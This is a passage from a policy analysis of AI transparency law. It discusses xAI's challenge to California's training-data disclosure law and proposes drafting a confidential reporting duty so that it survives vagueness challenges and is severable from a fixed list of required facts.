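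xAI is also suing California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It claimed that the law was too vague and forced it to share valuable data without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the two sides were due to file briefs through July (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

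Vagueness is a bigger problem for the draft than for California's law, which at least lists the topics developers must cover. Published examples, protection for conduct that guidance permits, and the rule against penalising reasonable decisions give developers fairer warning. Even with these safeguards, an American court could well overturn a fine for the first failure of a new kind.

Asking for facts instead of judgements would limit the damage. Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend this for public disclosure laws, and the same advice can apply to a confidential notice. Tarn would report its test results and what it did about them, without having to declare its model dangerous.

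The open-ended duty should also be in a separate section from the fixed list, with a provision that if a court strikes down one, the other stays in force. In the Oregon case, the manufacturers' main arguments were only against the requirement to explain price rises. The trial judge still struck down the whole reporting requirement, because he thought the state had waited too long to raise the question of saving the rest. The appeals court reversed him, but a state with separate sections would not have needed an appeal to keep its list.
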